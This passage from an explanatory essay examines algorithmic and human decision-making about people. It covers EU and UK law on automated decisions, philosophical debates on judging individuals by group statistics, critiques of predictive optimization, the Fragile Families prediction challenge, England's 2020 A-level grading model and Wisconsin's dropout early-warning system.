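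National governments may not want this change. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position, lists amendments on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and research, but none to Article 22. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, after which the institutions still had to negotiate a final text. Article 22 therefore remained in force unchanged.

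Another part of the package, already law, postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Those duties cover many systems for school admissions, hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

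The duties in Article 14 concern the reviewer's understanding of the system. They should help her notice an implausible score, but they do not require her to contact the applicant or look for facts outside the record. If an employer trained its reviewers well and gave them full power to override the system, but showed them only the applicant's score and résumé, they still could not tell which applicants with an employment gap had been carers.

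### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not qualify as meaningful involvement.

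Institutions in the UK now have more freedom to automate decisions about people. Mills & Reeve explain that a company can justify these decisions by its own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. The company must still tell people about the decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK.

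The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed the same idea under the earlier law in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). It said reviewers should actively weigh the system's recommendation, have the authority to reject it, and consider other factors as well as the system's input data. This is closer than Article 14 of the AI Act to what advocates of discretion want, since those other factors could include the reason for a gap in someone's résumé. But neither the guidance nor the American and EU laws on automated decisions give reviewers any new power to waive an eligibility rule. Lawmakers who want officials to respond to unforeseen circumstances usually have to provide for it in the benefit law itself, for example with a clause that permits exceptions for hardship.

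### Favouritism and unequal treatment

The main objection to discretion is that an official who can make an exception for a carer can also make one for a friend, or refuse one to somebody she dislikes. Lipsky's own book gives reasons to take this seriously, since it describes how overworked officials ration their time, rely on stereotypes, and concentrate on the clients who seem most likely to succeed. People who argue confidently may also get more from a review than people who find officials intimidating.

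Experiments with caseworkers support the concern. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues asked welfare case managers in Florida whether they would financially penalise invented clients who had broken programme rules. The researchers varied the client's apparent ethnicity and whether the description included something discrediting, such as an earlier penalty. The discrediting detail made case managers more likely to penalise Black and Latina clients but not white ones. Administrative data on real clients were consistent with this finding for Black clients but mixed for Latina clients. The case managers all worked under the same rules, so the difference came from how they used their discretion.

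The résumé example shows that human review can reduce mistakes and still create inequality. Suppose 60 of the 120 carers were born in the country and 60 abroad. A reviewer interviews everyone with a gap. She identifies and rejects all 80 people dismissed for poor work, but she believes only 60% of the foreign-born carers, compared with 90% of the native-born ones, so she accepts 36 and 54 of them respectively. Of these 90 people, 27 will fail in the job. Among those she rejects, 21 carers and 16 others would have succeeded, so she makes 64 mistakes in total. The automatic rule that rejected everyone with a gap made 100, but it treated both groups of carers alike. Foreign-born carers have a better chance with the reviewer than under the rule, but a worse chance than equally good native-born carers. If the employer has only a few posts to fill, some foreign-born carers will lose a job to a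 native-born carer who is no better qualified.

Defenders of discretion reply that consistent rules can be unfair too, as the Austrian model was to fathers with care duties. As Bovens and Zouridis pointed out, taking discretion away from caseworkers gives more of it to designers. A prejudiced caseworker affects her own clients, whereas a designer's mistaken assumption affects everybody in the system. But a uniform mistake leaves the same trace in every file, which makes it easier to find and correct if someone has access to the files and a reason to look.

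Most defenders also want limits on discretion. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments should confine it to where it is needed, structure it with published criteria, and check it through supervision and appeals. A benefits agency could let reviewers depart from a recommendation only for a written reason, and have a second official review a sample of those cases. It could also compare how often reviewers make exceptions for different groups. A difference would not prove favouritism, because one group might include more carers, but the agency could start looking for the cause in the written reasons.

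These controls take time, and they can make reviewers cautious. If an official has to write a page to justify an exception and nothing to approve a recommendation, she may approve cases she would otherwise have questioned. An agency can reduce this problem by requiring a short reason for every decision, or by checking a sample of approvals as closely as it checks exceptions.

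## The view that people should not be judged by group statistics

A reviewer may listen to an applicant and still reject her because of how people like her usually behave. *Differences That Make a Difference* considers a well-qualified, ambitious young woman who has never thought of leaving a job to raise children or support a spouse. She asks a prospective employer not to judge her by her group. Even if the employer's figures on young women are correct, she still seems to have grounds for complaint.

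People who share her objection make two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other. The moral claim is that an institution wrongs people by treating them only as members of a statistical group, even if their scores are accurate. The practical claim is that institutions should stop basing some decisions on predictions about individuals, because the predictions do not do what their developers promise.

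### What treating someone as an individual requires

The simplest version of the moral claim forbids any judgement based on group membership. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) tests it with the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store. The child sees a stranger in an official-looking uniform and expects the stranger to help. She is judging the stranger entirely by group membership and may be mistaken, but she has done nothing wrong.

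In 2011 the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition that avoids this problem. As Beeghly reports it, treating someone as an individual means taking account of all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. The child meets this standard because she has no other information. An employer that rejects everyone with a gap in their résumé does not meet it if a short phone call would have revealed the reason. Whether information is reasonably available depends partly on how much time or money it takes to get. Ten-minute calls to all 200 applicants in the earlier example would take about 33 hours and could roughly halve the number of mistakes.

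The definition doesn't explain why the duty matters. Beeghly points out that someone who ignores what she knows about a cup in her cupboard has failed to treat it as an individual but hasn't wronged the cup. Lippert-Rasmussen himself doesn't think failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself. He judges discrimination by the harm it does.

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, bases the duty to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. His account, first set out in *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013), still allows generalising about people. A person is autonomous in two senses: she can reflect and make her own choices, and over time those choices make her life partly her own work. Eidelson (2020) compares judging someone without considering her choices with assessing a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials.

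He draws two conditions from this. Under the *character condition*, anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Under the *agency condition*, predictions about her choices must leave room for her to choose otherwise. Beeghly gives the example of a guest who expects a woman at a party to pick up a baby. The guest leaves the choice to her if he expects this because he thinks women generally love babies, but not if he thinks biology compels her.

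Eidelson gives the example of a man who is turned down for a job, or for admission to the bar, because of his criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The statistics on reoffending may be accurate, but the decision ignores what he has since made of himself.

Respect in this sense can require more data about a person, including her race. Suppose a graduate school treats the number of mentors an applicant has had as evidence of intellectual engagement. Professors are more likely to respond to white men who approach them, so this number overstates the engagement of white men and understates that of others. An admissions committee that doesn't know applicants' race can't correct for this.

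Beeghly's main objection to both definitions concerns a man on a bus who passes gay rights protesters and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect that taught him this, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. He has no better evidence reasonably available, so he may satisfy both definitions, although his judgement is clearly wrong. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only in combination with other values, such as respect.

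An institution can also cause its own lack of evidence about a person. If an agency's form has no field for rehabilitation, the deciding official may have no evidence of it. If that excused the agency, it could satisfy its duty by asking fewer questions. The duty therefore has to cover what an institution chooses to record as well as how it uses the record.

### A crowd that mostly did not pay

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a well-known puzzle about group statistics in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue one spectator for the price of admission. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay. The organisers could win with the same evidence against everyone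 else in the crowd, and so collect 1,000 payments on top of the 499 they already have.

A higher percentage doesn't remove the unease. If 900 of the 1,000 had not paid, still nothing would connect this man with not paying. But a court would readily listen to a witness who reported seeing him climb the fence, even if such witnesses are wrong more than one time in ten. The witness must therefore add something other than a higher probability.

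Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is used to prove. If the man climbed the fence, that caused the witness to see him and report it. The behaviour of the rest of the crowd has no such connection with his. Evidence can also share a cause with the fact in question. An applicant's poor work may have led to his dismissal, which left a gap in his résumé, and may also cause him to fail in his next job. A carer's gap has no such link to how well she would work. The employer sees the same gap in both cases, so it can't tell whether it has the right kind of evidence.

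A court that wants to make as few mistakes as possible could still ask why causes should matter. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a reason in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence. But 899 of the 1,000 spectators would still have been gatecrashers, so the statistical case against him would have been almost the same.

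They argue that sensitivity matters because of incentives. Suppose admission costs £20, and a court orders every spectator to pay if most of the crowd hasn't paid. Someone who paid at the gate then spends £40 and a gatecrasher spends £20, so people have a reason not to pay at the gate. Similarly, if a benefits agency stops payments to everyone whose profile has a high rate of fraud, claimants with that profile gain nothing by being honest.

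This argument is strongest when an institution accuses or punishes people for something they could have avoided. It has little force against a hospital that offers cancer screening to everyone over 50, since the hospital isn't blaming its patients or trying to influence their conduct.

### Which group's rate is hers?

The gatecrasher puzzle depends on the assumption that the crowd is the right group for calculating the probability that the man did not pay. But he might also belong to a group of season-ticket holders, nearly all of whom paid. This is another instance of the reference class problem, which John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

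This advice doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose an applicant with a gap in her résumé used to be a nurse. Half of all applicants with a gap succeed in the job, as do 80% of former nurses. The employer has hired only four former nurses with a gap, and one of them succeeded, but four people are too few to make that 25% rate reliable. If the true rate were 60%, there would still be about an 18% chance that no more than one of the four would succeed. The two larger groups have reliable rates, but neither is narrower than the other in Reichenbach's sense, because neither contains the other. A statistical model could combine them, but it would have to assume how the effects of nursing and of a gap interact, and four cases are too few to confirm that assumption.

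The Austrian employment model drops features until a client's group is large enough. Dropping them in a different order could put her in a different group and give her a different score. A larger database allows narrower groups, but a group containing only her would have no success rate until she had done the job.

Human reviewers face the same problem, because a reviewer who thinks that carers or former nurses usually do well has also chosen a group to judge the person by.

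### Schauer's reply

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer develops this point into a general defence of judging people by their groups in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Beeghly quotes him as saying that the belief that it is wrong to rely on sound but imperfect generalisations "may not even be plausible".

Schauer sets aside generalisations that have no basis in fact, because the dispute is about those that hold more often for a group than for other people, although not for every member. He argues that evidence people think of as individual also depends on such generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who stand close by in good light usually describe events correctly. If an airline replaced a fixed retirement age for pilots with medical tests, it would still be inferring how one pilot will perform from how others with similar results have performed.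 The test places the pilot in a narrower group, which may well be an improvement.

A reviewer who interviews a carer also relies on generalisations. She may believe the carer because the carer tells a detailed story and answers calmly, which assumes that honest people generally behave like that. The reviewer may never have checked this assumption, whereas others can check the assumptions in a published formula. Schauer argues that the choice is always between better and worse generalisations, and that calling one of them individual judgement does not make it more accurate.

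He also thinks general rules have advantages unrelated to accuracy. They treat everyone they cover alike, and they limit what an official can do to people she dislikes. But he doesn't defend every accurate generalisation. His main example is race, which institutions may have reason to exclude even when it is predictive, partly because people tend to give it too much weight.

Schauer's reply refutes the case for a complete ban on generalising, but it is a much weaker objection to Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson, who both allow the use of statistics. If the choice is between better and worse generalisations, an institution that uses a worse one when a better one was available has to justify doing so. Cost may be enough justification for a small employer filling a temporary post, but it is harder to accept from an agency that is about to stop someone's only income.

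The argument about incentives also holds. Unlike the crowd statistic, a witness's report depends on what the man did, so only a policy of relying on witnesses gives him a reason to pay. This is true even though, as Schauer rightly says, a witness's reliability is also a rate, and a witness and a crowd statistic can give a court the same probability.

Under both definitions, the ambitious young woman's complaint holds if the employer ignored her work history or what she said about her plans. It fails if the employer had no other relevant information and couldn't reasonably get any. She would then need a different objection, for example that employers who act on such figures make it harder for women as a group to advance.

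### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a practical argument against predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants according to a model's forecast of their first-year grades, but not if its software applies written rules or imitates past admissions decisions.

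They illustrate the dangers with a fictional American state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers who pass a driving test and have a low predicted risk of accidents. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more of them. But the model penalises teenagers from poorer neighbourhoods, so some families move house to improve a child's score. Accidents are too rare to train the model on, so the developers use speeding violations instead, and the gain in safety is smaller than they promised. Parents can't plan ahead because they don't know when their children will qualify. Teenagers who qualify come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks.

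To find out whether real systems have similar problems, Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages. They found 47 likely examples and chose eight with serious consequences. These predict reoffending (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny tool), job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. The researchers then checked each system against seven objections. Earlier sections discussed three of them, which are the poor fit between proxy and target, unrepresentative training data and gaming. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that a prediction may not show what to do, that errors fall unequally on different groups, and that people have no adequate way to contest a decision.

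A student may be likely to drop out because he is failing or because he plans to move to another city. Tutoring would help only in the first case, but his risk score may be the same in both. The Allegheny tool can likewise give a child a high score because of either poverty or abuse, although material help might be enough for a poor family. Prediction can also distract an institution from simpler remedies. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

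The objection about unequal errors has a mathematical basis. Suppose a risk score has only two values, 60% and 20%, and is calibrated for two groups of 100 defendants. In the first group, 75 people score 60% and 25 score 20%, so 50 reoffend. Of the 50 who do not, 30 had the high score, a false positive rate of 60%. In the second group, 25 people score 60% and 75 score 20%, so 30 reoffend. Of the 70 who do not, 10 had the high score, a false positive rate of 14%. A defendant who does not reoffend is therefore about four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although each score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Adjusting the algorithm to equalise the false positive rates would generally make it miscalibrated.

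Wang and colleagues also argue that giving people a real chance to contest a decision removes much of the saving that made automation attractive, and that none of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate chance.

The researchers report some evidence for each of the 56 combinations of system and objection. For more than half, the evidence is partial, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. All seven entries for the life insurance system are of this kind. The researchers attribute this partly to companies' secrecy and a lack of published studies. They did not measure how much harm each problem causes, so they can't show that every such system does more harm than good.

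They conclude, more modestly than the title suggests, that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate until its developers answer these objections, so that critics no longer have to prove each new system harmful. The presumption is stronger when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. The presumption matters little when a travel agency predicts who might like a holiday and sends them an advertisement.

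In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to statistical differences between groups. Even if COMPAS made equally many errors about Black and white defendants, jailing someone to prevent a crime he has not committed might still be unjust, because it fails to respect him as a responsible agent. This objection resembles Eidelson's agency condition. Narayanan considers it worth debating but does not take a side.

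Hiring software can also treat everyone badly without discriminating between groups. Narayanan describes a video-interview tool, Retorio, that gave the same recording a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Employers mostly use such tools to hire for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres. Narayanan thinks making people perform for software of unproven value demeans them.

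Narayanan also explains why a prediction is a poor substitute for a policy. Developers need a precise goal before they can train a model, but officials often discover what they value only by comparing concrete options, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959. Narayanan would keep automation, but he wants institutions to combine models with rules and with officials who can respond to unforeseen circumstances.

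### Do the alternatives err less?

Defenders of prediction answer that judges and written rules also make mistakes. Narayanan cites a simulation, published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, of American decisions about whom to jail before trial. They estimated that replacing judges' choices with predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. If that is right, refusing to use predictions also harms people, through crimes or jailings that could have been avoided.

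But the simulation, which compares two ways of choosing whom to detain, doesn't show what level of risk justifies detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is justified only if someone poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify such people. Other methods might give a different threshold, but without one, nobody can say that a better ranking leads to acceptable decisions.

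Kleinberg and other colleagues had earlier argued that some decisions need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Their main example was hip and knee replacement for older Americans, which does little good if the patient dies within a year. Reallocating the riskiest 10% of operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that this is nearly four wrong decisions for each right one. Their comparison leaves out the lower-risk patients who would receive those operations instead. But Wang and colleagues are right that a forecast of death doesn't show who would gain most from the surgery.

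Institutions can sometimes avoid choosing between people by helping more of them. Suppose an employment agency has £100,000 for courses that cost £200 a place, and 200 of its 1,000 clients will otherwise be out of work for years. Its present method fills 500 places and reaches 120 of those 200. A better model would cost £20,000, leaving money for only 400 places, so it would be worth buying only if those places reached more than 120 of the 200. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions. Offering every client a place would eliminate selection errors, but it would cost £200,000.

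Simple published rules are another alternative. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to categories such as health workers, essential workers and older people. Wang and colleagues argue that this worked better than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death would have. The public could understand and debate the categories, which also took account of what society owed to health workers. People could work out roughly when their turn would come. Age bands are group statistics too, so these rules would not satisfy someone who objects to all generalisation. Rules can also be crude, and well-organised groups may lobby for priority.

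When places are limited, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which selects at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. They think this could suit college admissions or research grants, but not bail, where equal treatment matters more. Suppose an employer has 50 posts for the 200 applicants with a gap in their résumés, who all have a score of 50%. It can expect 25 successful employees however it uses the record to choose. Drawing lots gives every applicant the same chance without reducing accuracy. It would also avoid the problem of selective labels. A lottery loses more accuracy as the record gets better at distinguishing applicants who will succeed from those who will not.

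## How much of a pupil's future is in the records?

An employer who draws lots loses no accuracy when the record can't separate applicants who would succeed from those who would fail. The five positions differ first on how well records can make this distinction. Schools are a good place to test it because they collect data on the same children for years and can later see how the children did. The case for relying on records is much stronger if the only thing missing from them is luck than if a teacher or relative knows something decisive that was never recorded.

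### A contest to predict six outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children's mothers, fathers and teachers, and later the children. They had also visited the families' homes to give vocabulary and reading tests and to observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were nine, the study had recorded 12,942 variables about 4,242 families.

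The study had also collected data when the children were 15, which outside researchers had not yet seen. The organisers chose six outcomes from these data: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (roughly, perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They gave competitors these outcomes for half of the families and asked them to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

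The organisers scored each entry by comparing its squared error with the error from predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

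The organisers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate. The other 12,938 variables therefore added little accuracy, at least with the methods the teams used.

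A better method would probably not have changed the result much. The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to make large errors about the same families, particularly those whose children had unusually high or low grades.

The low scores apply to one group of families and one set of questions. To protect privacy, the organisers removed geographic information, which may matter a great deal to a child's schooling. The scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes are also hard to compare with one another. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job, so the same R² can mean different things for the two outcomes.

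A score of 0.19 can still be useful. It implies a correlation of about 0.44 between predicted and actual grades. If both are normally distributed and a school offers tutoring to the tenth of its pupils with the lowest predicted grades, about 29% of those pupils will finish in the bottom tenth, compared with 10% if the school had chosen at random. That makes the prediction a reasonable way to offer tutoring but a poor basis for refusing someone a place, because 71% of the chosen pupils would finish above the bottom tenth.

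Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the contest, thought the results arose either because luck plays a major part in people's lives or because social scientists' theories leave out important variables, according to her university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Forty families

Asking the families is one way to choose between these explanations. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted 114 interviews with members of 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the contest's best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

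Some decisive events happened after the last survey the model used. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood and married parents with steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, usually worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision. In the term the researchers happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

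In other cases, the relevant events happened early enough to be recorded, but the surveys missed them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her average was 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house, but her survey answer put her in the same category as children who were merely distant from their mothers. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and hers was 1.25.

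Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in such predictions into two parts. If Y is a child's grade average, X is the record and f(X) is the model's prediction, then

average squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term is the irreducible error that Perez-Lebel and colleagues also describe. The second, learning error, combines their calibration loss and grouping loss. Data on more children would reduce only the learning error. To reduce the irreducible error, researchers would need to add a question to the survey or use a more recent survey.

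However, adding questions also gives a model more to estimate. With 1,000 facts about each child, a model that gives a weight to every fact and every pair of facts has 500,500 weights to estimate, and the contest provided grades for only 2,121 children. New facts can therefore make the best possible prediction more accurate but harder to find. For the same reason, the contest's low scores do not show how much of the error was irreducible.

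The interviews also help show whether anyone could have known the missing facts. When Bella was nine, nobody could have known that her father would die, but a teacher who saw her regularly in the following years might have heard about it. Lola's neighbour and grandparents knew at the time how much they were helping. But Hennessey recalled crying at school while the staff had no idea what was wrong, so asking her teachers might not have improved the prediction. A reviewer would sometimes need to speak to the child or her relatives, and to do so more than once.

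These stories are weaker evidence than they may seem. The families knew how the children had done, and so did a second interviewer who asked follow-up questions at the end, though the main interviewers did not. People tend to look for reasons after something has gone well or badly. The study also can't show how many children with a helpful neighbour got poor grades anyway. The researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that they thought would have made the predictions much better. In the résumé example, by contrast, one extra fact, the reason for a gap, cut mistakes by almost half. If each child's missing fact is different, a school can't solve the problem by adding one column to its records.

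### England's A-level grades in 2020

In 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the COVID-19 pandemic. These included A levels, which most university applicants take at about 18. The government still needed a grade for every pupil, and schools had staff who knew their pupils well. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce the grades without exams. The executive summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method.

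Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought she would most likely have achieved in each subject, then ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual asked for rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their exact grades.

The model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. It started from the school's results in previous years and adjusted for prior attainment, raising or lowering the expected results if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In a large class, the teachers' own grades had no effect.

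Ofqual made an exception where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, based on the sizes of its current and past classes. Past results are a poor guide for groups this small, so the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and in the smallest groups it used those grades unchanged.

Suppose that 20 pupils at a school take mathematics. In previous years, 20% of the school's pupils got a B, 40% a C, 30% a D and 10% an E, and nobody got an A or A*, the highest grade. If this year's class is like earlier ones, the model assigns four Bs, eight Cs, six Ds and two Es. The teachers rank their best pupil first and are sure that she would have earned an A*, but she gets a B.

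The adjustment for prior attainment may not help her. Suppose 40% of pupils nationally with her earlier exam results get an A or A*, and her classmates are no stronger than their predecessors. She adds only 0.4 to the expected number of As in the class, which rounds down to zero. (Ofqual's actual calculation was more complicated.) The ranking doesn't help either, because it shows that she is ahead of the second pupil but not by how much. If she had been one of four pupils at a school where few people took mathematics, she would have kept the A*.

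According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' 718,276 A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The small-class exception favoured independent (private) schools, where about 8% of entries came from small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 18-year-olds. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points from 2019 at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

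When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, predictions in 51 of 55 A-level subjects were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils. Ofqual also found no evidence of systematic bias against pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. But one grade can decide whether a pupil gets into her chosen university, and a model that treats disadvantaged pupils fairly on average can still mark down an exceptional pupil at a school with weak past results.

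Pupils received the calculated grades on 13 August. Critics objected that a pupil's grade depended partly on how earlier pupils at her school had done. This resembles Eidelson's complaint about decisions that ignore what a person has made of herself, since two years of hard work could not lift a pupil above the best grade the model allowed for her school. After widespread criticism, Ofqual and the government dropped the model on 17 August. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, so 97.8% of the final A-level grades were the teachers' own.

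In the final 2020 results, the share of grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and the share at B or above was 14.3 points higher. Ofqual had already calculated that the teachers' grades would raise the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%. It is very unlikely that the pupils of 2020 were that much better than those of 2019.

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Suppose ten pupils would each get an A on a good day and a B on a bad one, and six days in ten are good. A teacher who assumes a good day for everyone awards ten As, but exams would have produced about six. She may give too many high grades even if she knows each pupil very well. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so pupils of similar ability could get different grades.

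This counts against relying on teachers' knowledge alone, although it doesn't show that they ranked their pupils badly. Nobody sat the exams, so nobody can check how many of the lowered grades were correct. Ofqual's method was close to what defenders of formulas recommend, in which people supply observations and a formula combines them. Its weakness was that it used only rankings from teachers of large classes, so a teacher who ranked a pupil first had no effective way to report that this pupil was the best the school had ever had.

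### Wisconsin's warnings about dropping out

A school's past results may be more useful for deciding where extra help should go than for deciding what grade a particular pupil deserves. Evidence comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, attendance, family income and characteristics of the school, to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time. It labelled the pupil's risk as low, moderate or high. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

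Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the pupils it rated low-risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those rated moderate-risk and just under 70% of those rated high-risk. In random pairs of one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, the system gave the on-time graduate the better score about 80% of the time.

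The system therefore ranked pupils fairly well, but most of those it labelled high-risk graduated on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. On these figures, only about half of the pupils who failed to graduate on time had been labelled high-risk.

The scores were also too pessimistic, and more so for white pupils. Among groups of pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the average predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A counsellor who started with the worst scores would have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

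To find out whether the labels helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff. Such pupils are very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. They estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could have been zero. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff and may not hold for those at much greater risk.

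The effect may be uncertain partly because a label doesn't specify what a school should do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the education department did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether pupils received help that didn't work or received no help.

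### Does a school need to know the individual?

Perdomo and colleagues then tested how much the facts about individual pupils had contributed to the predictions. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils with the worst scores from each model, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second, compared with about 90% statewide. Most of the gap between the worst-scoring pupils and the state average was therefore visible without any information about individual pupils.

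The researchers attribute this to the sharp economic and racial segregation between Wisconsin's school districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all its dropouts. They argue that a programme aimed at whole schools would raise the graduation rate as much as one aimed at individuals. It would also be simpler, and could include smaller classes or better buildings, which a school cannot give to pupils individually. They advise against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

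Their argument depends on how the help works. If it adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. If it instead works for one in five of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the results differ. The group chosen with individual facts contains 390 such pupils per 1,000 and the group chosen by school contains 320, so the programme produces 78 more graduates in the first group and 64 in the second. But the pupils chosen by school had better test scores and attendance, and may have been easier to help. Only a trial of the help could show which assumption is right.

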